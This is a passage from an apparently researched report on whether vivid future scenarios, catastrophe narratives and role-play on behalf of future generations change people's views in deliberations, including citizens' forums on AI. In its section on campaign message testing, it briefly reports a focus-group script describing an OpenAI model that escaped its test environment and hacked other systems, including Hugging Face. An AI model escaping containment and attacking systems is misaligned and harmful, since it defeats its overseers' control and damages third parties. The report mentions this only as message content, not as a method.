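Experts' opinions seem harder to change, though the evidence is thin. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. ("P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,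 and another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account shifted them no more than the magazine article did. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field takes this as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text can't change. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a simple comparison between two of them would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect of the As-If Machine on attitudes. Only about a tenth of the people who received the survey answered it, and they may have been the ones with the strongest opinions.

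### Whether catastrophe stories crowd out present harms

Critics of AI catastrophe stories often argue that people who worry about extinction will stop worrying about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with the articles' opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

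The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

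In the second experiment, however, catastrophe headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, this drop fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, well within what chance could produce. So the evidence is fairly good that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals dismiss present harms, at least in the minutes after they read them.

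But this doesn't show that institutions can attend to everything at once. Someone filling in these rating scales can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as serious worries, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. Time and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another, which is why Nordmann and Rip put their objection in terms of opportunity costs. Voters might be equally worried about both problems while their government has time to pass only one bill. Hoes is suitably careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

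*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institutional version of the complaint. Talk of extinction is supposed to attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, help companies steer public debate towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from the harms AI is causing now.

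They find no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew to nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT could easily explain both the money and the growing fear. Even if the fear did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. They also point out that many people outside the industry, including academics and civil society figures, signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the reasoning can be judged independently of that.

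The debate lacks a measurement of attention itself, which a mini-public could supply quite cheaply. Organisers would randomly assign small groups to begin with either a catastrophe scenario or a case of present harm, then let each group set the rest of its agenda. If the groups that began with catastrophe spent far less time on present harms and made fewer recommendations about them, catastrophe stories would be crowding out present harms in the way that matters, regardless of how members answered on a rating scale.

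### What campaigners learn from testing messages

Campaigners also test stories about AI, but they do it to find the most effective ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would do most to get people involved, for instance by putting their names to a petition. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the firm Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they want to mobilise the public behind stronger AI policy.

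Researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Vivid messages did not always do well. A story-like line about an AI therapist who left someone unsure what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

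Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't quite show that. It ranks messages against each other, so one must come last even if all 18 are persuasive, and it doesn't compare people who saw a message with people who saw none. The story about a nerve agent increased concern in a randomised experiment, and the same subject may well be more effective in a story than in a slogan.

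Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, in July 2026, cited the heads of AI companies to warn of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the company replaced those warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Participants who might earlier have dismissed the danger as science fiction now took it seriously, and many were horrified.

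Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures and doesn't name the client who paid for the research. The company also changed other parts of the script between the rounds and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The most useful finding for mini-publics may be from the first round, in which participants supported six proposed safety measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. For measures like these, an organiser may not need a frightening scenario to find out what people want.

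### When a changed attitude is learning

The August focus groups were meant to persuade, but most of the participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. They learned something true and relevant, and it would have been odd if they hadn't changed their minds at all. Campaigners can inform people and neutral organisers can mislead them, so it makes more sense to ask what the change of mind depends on than to judge it by the organiser's motives.

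If the effect of a vivid scenario depends on its facts, a plain account of the same facts should have much the same effect, and people should change their minds back when they learn the facts were wrong. A false story should work about as well as a true one if the effect depends on how the story is told. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a technique that relies on the telling, advising campaigners to use the availability heuristic by telling vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". This may be good advice for a campaign, but a jury deciding which harms deserve the most attention needs to know how common they are.

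The satellite experiment is harder to classify. About a third of the substantive comments on what had worked described discovering hidden dependencies, often that card and phone payments rely on satellites. Someone who supports better protection for satellites because she has realised that she couldn't buy food without them has a good reason for her new opinion. But 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and about one in six were that it didn't explain how the attack caused the disruption or how policy could have prevented it. A participant who becomes more willing to pay for a policy without knowing what it would do has mostly learned that she doesn't want the disaster.

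The system also could not guarantee that its details were true. In one case, it suggested calling an aunt who had died. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that somebody could use it to make invented risks feel personal, although they think people are harder to manipulate when they write the story themselves and know the subject in advance.

Less informed people may have changed their minds more because they had more to learn, or because they were less able to notice when a story was wrong. Testing participants' knowledge afterwards could help separate these explanations. If the people whose attitudes changed most had also learned the most about the subject, that would support the first. Asking people beforehand what they care about would also help. A juror who has always valued independence and turns against an AI carer after reading how it locks an old man's front door is probably applying a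 value she already had.

Another good test would be to add an opposing story. Half the participants would write about a satellite attack, and the other half about losing their local clinic because the government had moved its budget to satellite security. If the clinic story lowered support for satellite security funding by as much as the attack story raised it, neither group's answers would be a reliable guide to what people want. Answers from people who wrote both stories, and then compared what they would lose under each policy, would be more reliable. Neither of the published experiments included an opposing story, and participants imagined only the harm that more funding might prevent.

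The same problem arises whenever a mini-public has to set priorities. A story about a rogue AI might raise support for spending on AI control, and a story about a flooded town might do the same for flood defences. If a personal story can raise support for any cause by half a standard deviation, an organiser who wants a jury to divide a budget has to provide a story for every competing cause or for none.

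## What happens when people deliberate on behalf of future generations

The parents in the experiment by Powdthavee and colleagues only had to read their letters from 2050. In other experiments, some participants speak for the people who will live in the imagined future. This is the most tested way of bringing an imagined future into a group discussion, but nearly all the evidence comes from studies of resource sharing, climate policy and town planning.

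Most deliberation on behalf of future generations uses Future Design, an approach that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues began developing in Japan in the early 2010s. Participants imagine travelling to a year such as 2060 without ageing. They describe the society they find there, work out how it developed from today's, and tell people in the present what to do. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design* calls the participants proxies for people who ordinarily can't express their preferences about decisions that will affect them. Participants often find this role difficult, so some organisers first ask them to judge earlier generations' decisions and say which ones they are grateful for.

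Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, is open about wanting to change people's preferences, which economists who design markets or voting rules normally take as given. Future Design aims to strengthen "futurability", the ability to feel happy about working for future generations' happiness even when it requires personal sacrifice. Like Intelligence Rising's aim of raising awareness, this aim suits a reform movement better than an attempt to find out what the public already values.

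### A game about leaving money for the next group

Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology and published it in 2017. Each "generation" was a group of three students, who had ten minutes to choose between two options and agree how to split the money. For the first generation, option A paid the group 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. If a group chose A, both options paid the next generation 900 yen less, while if it chose B, the amounts stayed the same. Choosing B therefore cost a group 900 yen and saved every later generation 900 yen.

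| Generation | Yen if every group chooses A | Yen if every group chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 2,700 |
| Fifth | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

Later generations can't reward or punish earlier ones, so a group that cares only about its own money will always choose A.

In seven of the twelve chains of generations, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of future groups. This person's pay still depended on what the current group chose and how it split the money. Groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option, B, 60 per cent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) for groups without one.

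The other two members changed their minds as well. By the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of them favoured B, compared with 28 per cent of students in groups without a representative. Discussions with a representative were also longer, averaging nearly six minutes instead of three and a half. The effect is large, but each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The 60 decisions were therefore not independent, and the result is less certain than a standard test suggests.

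### Yahaba plans for 2060

The first full-scale use of Future Design took place in 2015 in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, after the national government had asked local authorities to write visions for 2060. Over six months, some residents planned from the viewpoint of the present, while others acted as residents of 2060 and wore traditional festival coats called *happi* to help them get into the role. Hara and colleagues published the results in 2019.

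Saijo recounts that the present-day groups saw the future mainly as a continuation of current problems and worried, for example, about having too few nursing homes. The groups from 2060 started from what the town had. They proposed turning Mount Nansho, which inspired Kenji Miyazawa's *Night on the Galactic Railroad*, into a nature park dedicated to the writer.

Bringing the two kinds of group together was harder. Saijo warns that separate groups can become adversaries, one defending immediate concerns and the other long-term ones, and that their discussions often end in deadlock. In many later exercises, each participant has taken both viewpoints in turn. In Yahaba, there was a vote on specific proposals that fitted the town's existing goals. The town did not adopt the imaginary residents' vision as a whole, because a group of volunteers had no mandate to decide its future.

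The clearest agreement came in a later session on the water supply, when the same citizens proposed raising water rates, which the town then did. Their proposal is more impressive than a vision of a nature park because they would pay the higher bills themselves. In interviews six months after the first exercise, the group that had represented future generations said they had managed to "reconcile the interests of the current and future generations", according to the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*.

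These are the participants' own impressions, and the exercise wasn't a randomised experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways from the start. Yahaba shows that residents can plan this way and that a council can act on the results, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from imagining 2060.

### A randomised test in a Finnish citizens' assembly

Kulha and colleagues (2021), in *For the Sake of the Future*, ran a better-controlled test. The Finnish region of Satakunta was writing a strategy for 2050, and the researchers worked with the authorities to organise a citizens' assembly about it. They wrote to 6,000 residents, and 281 of the 1,049 who replied volunteered. The assembly moved online because of the pandemic, and 55 people took part.

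The researchers divided the participants at random into ten small groups. Before the discussion, five of the groups listened to a recording that asked them to imagine their home surroundings in 2050, including what they saw, whom they met and what was in the news. These participants wrote down their thoughts and considered what the people of 2050 would want people in 2020 to do. The other five groups went straight to the discussion. The whole process took four hours.

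Before and after the event, participants rated whether the region should plan mainly for its current inhabitants (0) or its future ones (10). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55. It rose in both kinds of group, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Participants who had imagined 2050 became more likely to agree that they sometimes try to see things from future generations' perspective, but they had just spent part of the day doing that. They didn't find taking that perspective easier than the others did, and their average score for ease was slightly lower.

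Participants as a whole also became a little more willing to accept higher taxes or a lower standard of living for the sake of future generations. A more concrete question about floods gave a different result. The three policies in that question would each prevent 30 destructive floods but divide the benefit differently.

| Policy | Floods prevented in this generation | Floods prevented in the next |
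|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Neither the discussion nor the imagined journey significantly changed which policy people preferred. Kulha and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation may not make people more altruistic when generations' interests conflict. A kinder explanation is that participants thought a flood was equally bad whenever it happened, and so had no reason to favour the next generation, however vividly they imagined it.

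With about 27 people in each condition, the study could reliably have detected only a large effect of the imagined journey, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. All ten groups discussed a plan for 2050, so the comparison groups were thinking about the future too. Because every participant received a briefing document and joined a discussion, we can't tell which of the two raised the average from 5.74 to 6.55.

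The Finnish exercise was also milder than the Japanese ones. In Yahaba, participants met face to face over months and represented future residents throughout. In Satakunta, they imagined themselves in 2050 and were then reminded to keep future people in mind. The results may differ because speaking for future people has a stronger effect than thinking about them, or because the Japanese exercises had no real effect and only seemed to because they lacked a proper control group.

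### Replications and failures

Results from other countries are just as mixed. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017) found that a representative of the future made no difference to groups of city dwellers in Bangladesh. The researchers then changed the procedure so that all three members of a group first said, as the next generation, what they would want the current one to choose. The members then chose again as themselves, and if the two choices conflicted, the majority decided.

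In a related experiment in Nepal, participants knew that the reasons for their decision would be made public and kept for future generations. The experiment used no role-play.

In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested the revised Bangladeshi procedure on 97 people, who each played alone and made a choice in each of 36 situations.

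| Players | What the researchers added | Sustainable choices without it | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in Kochi | One member speaks for later generations | 28% | 60% |
| Groups in Dhaka | One member speaks for later generations | About 30% | About 30% |
| Groups in Dhaka | Everyone speaks as the next generation, then chooses as themselves | About 30% | Over 80% |
| Participants in Nepal | Reasons made public and kept for future generations | 64% | 85% |
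| Individuals playing alone | They speak as the next generation, then choose as themselves | 34% | 45% |

The last result is less clear than it looks, because the 3,492 choices came from only 97 people. When Shahen and colleagues compared people instead of individual choices, the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.072). But the group that took the next generation's perspective happened to include fewer people who usually share generously. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated a larger, statistically significant effect of about 16 percentage points.

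Saijo is a co-author of nearly all the positive studies so far. Researchers in Taiwan (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a real policy question in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. They analysed 950 responses to an online survey in which a random half of the participants answered five open questions about future generations and took on the role of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme, which had none, by 11 per cent. They also mention an earlier study in which the same technique did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing, so the two results may be less inconsistent than they seem.

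The relative effects of discussion and perspective-taking vary between studies. In *Examining ecosystem services and disservices through deliberative socio-cultural valuation*, a study of how people value a park, participants didn't change their valuations after discussion alone, but changed several when the researchers asked them to consider future generations. In Satakunta, the average moved without any special exercise. Perhaps people think of future residents without prompting when they discuss a plan for 2050, whereas those discussing a park think mainly of their own visits.

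### Why speaking for the future changes minds

Suppose a citizens' jury asks one member to speak for the people of 2060 and then recommends higher taxes to pay for flood defences. The jurors may have discovered that they cared about those people more than they had realised. But the member's performance may have persuaded them, or they may have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear.

Obedience can't explain everything in the Kochi game. Three in ten representatives ended up favouring the selfish option despite their instructions, and many students with no assigned role moved towards the sustainable option, even though it cost them money.

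The pattern doesn't fit neatly with the discovery of a hidden value either. If the representative had helped people notice a concern for others that they already had, the effect should have been greatest in groups whose members were all generous. In those groups, about half chose the sustainable option with or without a representative. The representative made a difference only in groups with at least one less generous member. Shahen and colleagues also found a larger gain among people who usually put themselves first (from 20 to 39 per cent) than among generous people (from 45 to 56 per cent). These results could still reflect discovery if less generous people have more concern for others that they haven't noticed. The Kochi students also answered the questions about generosity after the game, so their choices may have affected how they described themselves.

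Social pressure would explain much of this. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested deliberation with people representing the future. Kuo and colleagues draw on this line of work to describe a "dual social pressure", in which the representative introduces a norm of caring about sustainability and weakens the group's existing norm of looking after itself. The Nepalese result fits this explanation, since participants behaved more sustainably when they knew that others would see their reasons. Pressure isn't always bad in a deliberation, where members are supposed to justify themselves to each other, but a jury that gives way to it hasn't necessarily revealed what its members value.

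The possibility that participants were trying to please the organisers is harder to rule out. The instructions in Kochi were fairly neutral and used the words "group" and "subgroup" instead of "society" and "generation". Even so, Kamijo and colleagues acknowledged that Japanese students with professors as instructors might have felt strong pressure to do what the experimenters seemed to want, and that this could have exaggerated the effect. The failure in Dhaka is consistent with this explanation, though the two places differ in many other ways.

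Researchers can separate obedience from a real change of mind by ending the role before the decision, as Shahen and colleagues did. Their participants spoke as the next generation, then made their choices as themselves. This is a better test than the Taiwanese survey, in which some respondents may still have been answering in character. But someone who has just told the current generation to be generous may feel like a hypocrite if she then takes the money. Having participants choose privately a few days later would reduce that problem.

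Adding an opposing advocate would show whether groups respond to the future in particular or to anyone with an official role. One member could speak for future residents and another, with equal standing, for poor pensioners alive today. If each moved the group by the same amount when speaking alone, the group would mainly be responding to the role. Researchers could test the organisers' influence by telling some groups that they suspect people sacrifice too much for the future. If the effect disappeared in those groups, it would have depended on participants wanting to please the researchers.

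Muradova and Beauvais, in *Can Intergenerational Perspective-Taking Transform Environmental Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Behavior?*, designed an experiment with 2,500 people in the United States and Britain. Some play an online adventure game in which they live through floods, fires and food shortages in 2121. Others play a similar game unrelated to the future or the environment, so playing a game can't by itself explain a difference between the groups. The researchers also invite everyone to sign a climate petition, and survey them again later. However, only the first game contains information about climate disasters, so the design can't separate the effect of taking a future person's perspective from the effect of learning what might happen to her.

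### From water bills to AI

Nobody appears to have used Future Design for AI policy. The applications Saijo reviews include water, farming, food, housing and decarbonisation, but not AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) discusses role-play as a way to explore AI's future, but players in the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising act for states and companies instead of for people born decades later.

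A workshop on human-AI accountability, described in *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (2026), comes somewhat closer. Participants considered detailed stories about named people and the AI agents they shared their routines with. Some proposed resolving a conflict by erasing the shared memories of a person and an agent, which led them to ask whether human control over those memories would undermine the agent's independence. One participant said the stories helped the group argue "in a very realistic manner". That suggests people can discuss unfamiliar relationships with AI seriously, but the workshop didn't test whether speaking for a future generation changes their judgement.

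### Nobody knows what future people will value

Everyone in the Kochi laboratory game knew that the next group wanted more yen, and people in 2050 will presumably want protection from floods. But a juror who speaks for people in 2070 about AI companions has to guess whether they will wish we had banned them. They might see the companions as an addiction that their grandparents should have prevented, or they might have grown up with them and regard a ban as cruel, especially if the technology has itself changed their moral standards. Two sincere representatives could demand opposite policies, and the jury would have no way to check which of them was right.

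A representative who doesn't know what future generations will want may fill in her own values, which then seem to have the backing of millions of unborn people. Unborn people can't complain if she gets their wishes wrong, as a living group could. Setälä (2024) argues in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that the representation of future generations is likely to remain inadequate.

People also treat imagined successors differently depending on how similar they seem. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments based on the Kochi game, with more than 3,000 participants in total. In one, researchers grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Participants made more sustainable choices when the future beneficiaries belonged to their own group, even though the groups meant almost nothing. The result was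 the same in the second experiment, where the groups were based on Japanese and Chinese nationality. So a jury may be more generous if its representative describes the people of 2070 as much like today's citizens than if she describes them as strangers devoted to their machines.

EU Policy Lab, the European Commission's in-house policy laboratory, describes one of its workshops in *Many futures, many voices* (2026). Participants first examined four backpacks that young citizens of 2040 had supposedly left behind, with items such as an "emotional sync patch" and a "sensory limitation visor" inside. They then talked to the owners, four characters voiced by AI, and considered which policies would support them. Participants pointed out that it was hard to design policies for people whose values were largely unknown.

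The silent objects led to the richest conversations, even though the talking characters could say what they wanted. Participants found some of the characters' answers too specific, which left less room for other interpretations, and the exchanges sometimes felt more like interrogations. When a character states her values clearly, what real people will value in 2040 remains just as uncertain, but participants may stop looking for answers other than hers.

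The EU Policy Lab based its objects and characters on early signs of change, and participants wanted reassurance that the futures weren't arbitrary. Such signs can make a future more plausible, but they are much better evidence of what people might own in 2040 than of what they will think is right.

A jury could limit the representative to matters on which people with very different values would probably agree. Someone speaking for people in 2070 can argue that they should be able to get rid of AI companions, even if she doesn't know whether they will like them. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that people can reverse. The representative could also ask whether anyone would still know how to care for lonely people without the machines.

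## Whether group deliberation corrects the pull of a scenario

Members of a mini-public spend hours or weeks discussing a scenario with each other and questioning experts. Defenders of imagined futures expect this to remove much of the scenario's influence, while critics expect groups to amplify it. Past deliberations offer little evidence either way, because nearly all the large ones about AI dealt with systems that already existed or soon would, and none compared groups that had read a vivid scenario with groups that hadn't.

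### How discussion could weaken or strengthen a story

Discussion can correct a story when a participant knows something the story leaves out. Suppose a jury reads about the hospital AI that refuses an elderly man a bed and gives no reason. A nurse on the jury may point out that doctors refuse beds too and don't always explain themselves well. One expert may describe how such systems could give reasons, and another may doubt that those reasons would be accurate. James Fishkin points to this kind of exchange in defending Stanford's deliberative polls. Participants "grappled with the pros and cons of each proposal", he told Stanford CDDRL, and panels of competing experts answered their questions.

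But talking only to people who have read the same story may not help much. Let each juror's estimate of how likely a harm is be

estimate = true chance + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the push that the story gives everyone and *e* is the juror's own error, which may be too high or too low. If discussion works roughly like averaging, it shrinks the individual errors. With ten jurors whose own errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 15/√10, or about 5 points. If the story added 10 points to everyone's estimate, the average is still 10 points too high. Removing that error takes knowledge from outside the story.

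Critics of deliberation think group discussion can make a distortion worse. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb 2011) describes a "polarization cascade", in which people in the minority adopt the majority's view because they hear more arguments for it, even if those arguments are no better. If seven of ten jurors found the hospital story alarming and each juror gives one reason, the group hears seven reasons for alarm and three for calm. Once one of the three changes her mind, the balance is eight to two. Others in the minority may keep quiet to avoid standing out. A story could start this process by creating the first majority, so that a small effect on each juror becomes a large effect on the group's recommendations.

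Deliberation could correct a scenario's pull on some questions but not on others, even within the same jury. Experts can correct a claim about how hospitals work now, but they can say much less about what hospitals will be like in 2045, so the more vocal side may win that argument.

### A deliberation with a speculative briefing

The closest precedent for a deliberation on advanced AI is the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which American universities ran in March 2008. Participants discussed using nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to enhance human abilities. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports that 74 people took part in six groups across the United States. They met in person for a weekend, joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, and then met for another weekend to write recommendations.

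The organisers recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid each participant 500 dollars. The panels roughly matched the country in sex, race and age, but only 9 per cent of participants were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent nationally.

Before the first meeting, everyone received a 61-page briefing that included six fictional scenes, which scientists had checked for technical plausibility. In one, a chip streams information into its owner's brain overnight, but the owner can sleep only inside a "disruptor cage" fitted to the head and neck. In another, a prison has no bars because guards have injected the inmates with drugs that radio signals can release. Crossing the first boundary makes a prisoner dizzy, crossing the next sedates him, and crossing the last kills him. The other scenes featured printed organs, eyes with night vision, a home device that detects illness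 before symptoms appear, and a system that tracks people through DNA in sewage.

Most of the scenes read like product announcements, full of technical detail but with no named characters and hardly any plot. They therefore tested a different kind of vividness from that of the story about the daughter at the hospital.

Cobb reports how opinions changed on five possible applications, for the 73 or so people who answered both times.

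| Application | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |
| Brain enhancements that deliver information during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
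| Implants that catch diseases early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |

Participants turned against everything except the medical implant, although the change in the prisoner case could be due to chance. The scenes had mostly presented these products very favorably, so participants clearly didn't just accept what they were shown. Discussion may have made them skeptical, or the scenes may have put them off individually before the discussion began.

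The scenes also don't explain the pattern very well. Support fell most for brain-to-brain communication, which none of the six scenes showed. The scene about detecting disease was as enthusiastic as the one about bionic eyes, yet opinion moved on only one of the two technologies. A better explanation is that participants distinguished between treating illness and enhancing healthy people. Five of the six groups recommended giving funding priority to the treatment of disease, and Cobb notes that Americans generally express the same preference in representative polls. This is modest evidence that speculative material can bring out a value people already hold.

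Answers to the forum's general questions are harder to interpret. The share of participants who expressed worry rose from 65 to 80 per cent, while the share who were hopeful stayed at 98 per cent. Hamlett and colleagues also report that the share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent, but on another question the share who thought the benefits were greater doubled.

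| View of human enhancement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Benefits and risks are equal | 16% | 23% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Both optimism and pessimism could grow because more than half of the participants began with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share of optimists fell from about 51 to 47 per cent, while the share of pessimists rose from 13 to 29 per cent. Most people, then, formed an opinion at the forum rather than having an existing one corrected or distorted. Fischhoff and Slovic would expect the choice of materials to matter most in this situation.

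### Whether the groups talked themselves into it

Cobb tested for polarisation cascades by comparing the six sites. A cascade should move a group further in the direction it leaned at the start and make its members' views more alike. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group moved further in its original direction, and the change was small. On worry, all six groups began on the unworried side of the scale, but four became more worried, one stayed the same and Wisconsin became slightly less worried. On hope, four groups moved further in their original direction, but none by a statistically significant amount.

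This is mildly reassuring, but between 6 and 14 people answered at each site, so only a large effect would have been noticeable. Cobb also suspects that social pressure was weak because few participants cared about the subject beforehand, and thinks the result could be different for a more contentious subject. AI is now much more contentious than nanotechnology was in 2008.

A more basic limitation is that the test detects only groups drifting in their own directions. Every participant had received the same briefing, so any influence it had would have pushed all six groups the same way, whichever way they leaned at the start. The rise in worry at most sites could have come from that influence or from learning about real risks.

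Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, and they became much more confident in their correct answers. But Cobb found that people's knowledge scores didn't explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. This weakens the simplest argument for correction, that people change their minds because they learn the facts. However, the questions may have covered facts that don't bear on those opinions. For example, participants were asked what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing the answer doesn't give anyone a reason to oppose bionic eyes.

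As another reason to doubt that group pressure distorted the results, Hamlett and colleagues note that 81 per cent of participants personally endorsed almost every major point in their group's report. This is good evidence that people weren't hiding their disagreement, but it doesn't rule out a polarisation cascade, because someone won over by the size of the majority will endorse the report sincerely.

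Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011) found in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* that participants noticed the organisers' power over the exercise and negotiated it, in ways that affected the quality of the discussion. People who notice that the organisers chose their reading may be more willing to question it.

### Deliberations about AI

The table sets the 2008 forum beside eight deliberations about AI.

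| Exercise | Technology and time horizon | Future scenario | Example of a reported change | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human enhancement, US, 2008 | Speculative, no dates | Six fictional scenes | Support for brain-to-brain implants fell from 31% to 11% | No |
| Public-sector AI, Norway | Near-term | No, three specific uses | Overall support for AI rose | Yes |
| Meta forum, October 2023 | Chatbots of the time | No, lists of pros and cons | US opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52% | Yes |
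| Meta forum, October 2024 | AI agents, present and near-term | No, lists of costs and benefits | Few figures; AI use in Turkey rose from nearly 70% to 84% | Yes |
| Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | Decision-making algorithms, present | None described | None in the summary | Yes |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | AI agents, present and near-term | None described | None in the announcement | None mentioned |
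| AI wearables, November 2025 | Present and near-term | None described | None in the announcement | None mentioned |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | Mostly present, some anticipation | None described | More favourable view of AI | None mentioned |
| UK skills dialogue, published 2026 | 2, 5 and 10 years ahead | Six areas of life | Qualitative findings only | None mentioned |

Seven of the eight AI exercises dealt with AI that people were already using or soon would be. Only the British dialogue involved a date as far as ten years away. No exercise combined an imagined long-range future, opinions measured before and after, and a control group.

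*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed figures. At Meta's 2023 forum, 1,545 participants spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. The same proposals didn't shift everyone's views in the same direction. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 38 to 54 per cent. In Germany it fell from 42 to 40 per cent, while the share opposed rose from 37 to 45 per cent. On other questions, the countries moved together. For example, opposition to chatbots that use people's past conversations without telling them rose by 11 to 16 percentage points in all four countries.

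This suggests that a briefing with arguments on both sides leaves people room to reach their own conclusions, although the national discussions could have diverged for other reasons. The gap between people who used chatbots and people who didn't also generally narrowed, which should reassure anyone who fears that discussion drives people apart.

Participants who doubted what the briefing said about chatbots could also try one that evening, a check that a jury on 2045 would lack. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country during the forum.

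All these figures are raw changes. Estimating the effect of deliberation would mean subtracting any change in the control group, the 1,108 people who filled in both surveys but didn't deliberate. Even then, the comparison wouldn't be perfectly fair. The polling firm YouGov had divided interested people between the forum and the control group, but only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum took part, whereas 74 per cent of the control group finished. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be readier than others to change their minds about them.

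A second forum on AI, in October 2024, brought together 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 more as controls. Participants considered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI lost support during the event. A year earlier, a similar claim about chatbots had gained support, by as much as 11 points in Spain. These results don't contradict each other, because the countries and the technology differed, but it would be unwise to treat either change as what people in general conclude once they are well informed.

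The agents in this forum were close to existing products, and the proposals covered issues such as what an agent should remember and when it should ask a question. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* connects the findings to "personal superintelligence on the horizon". Participants who want an agent to ask before it remembers their preferences haven't said how they feel about a machine far more intelligent than they are.

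Stanford's polls in late 2025 were just as focused on the present. In October, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In November, 550 people in the United States and India discussed wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*).

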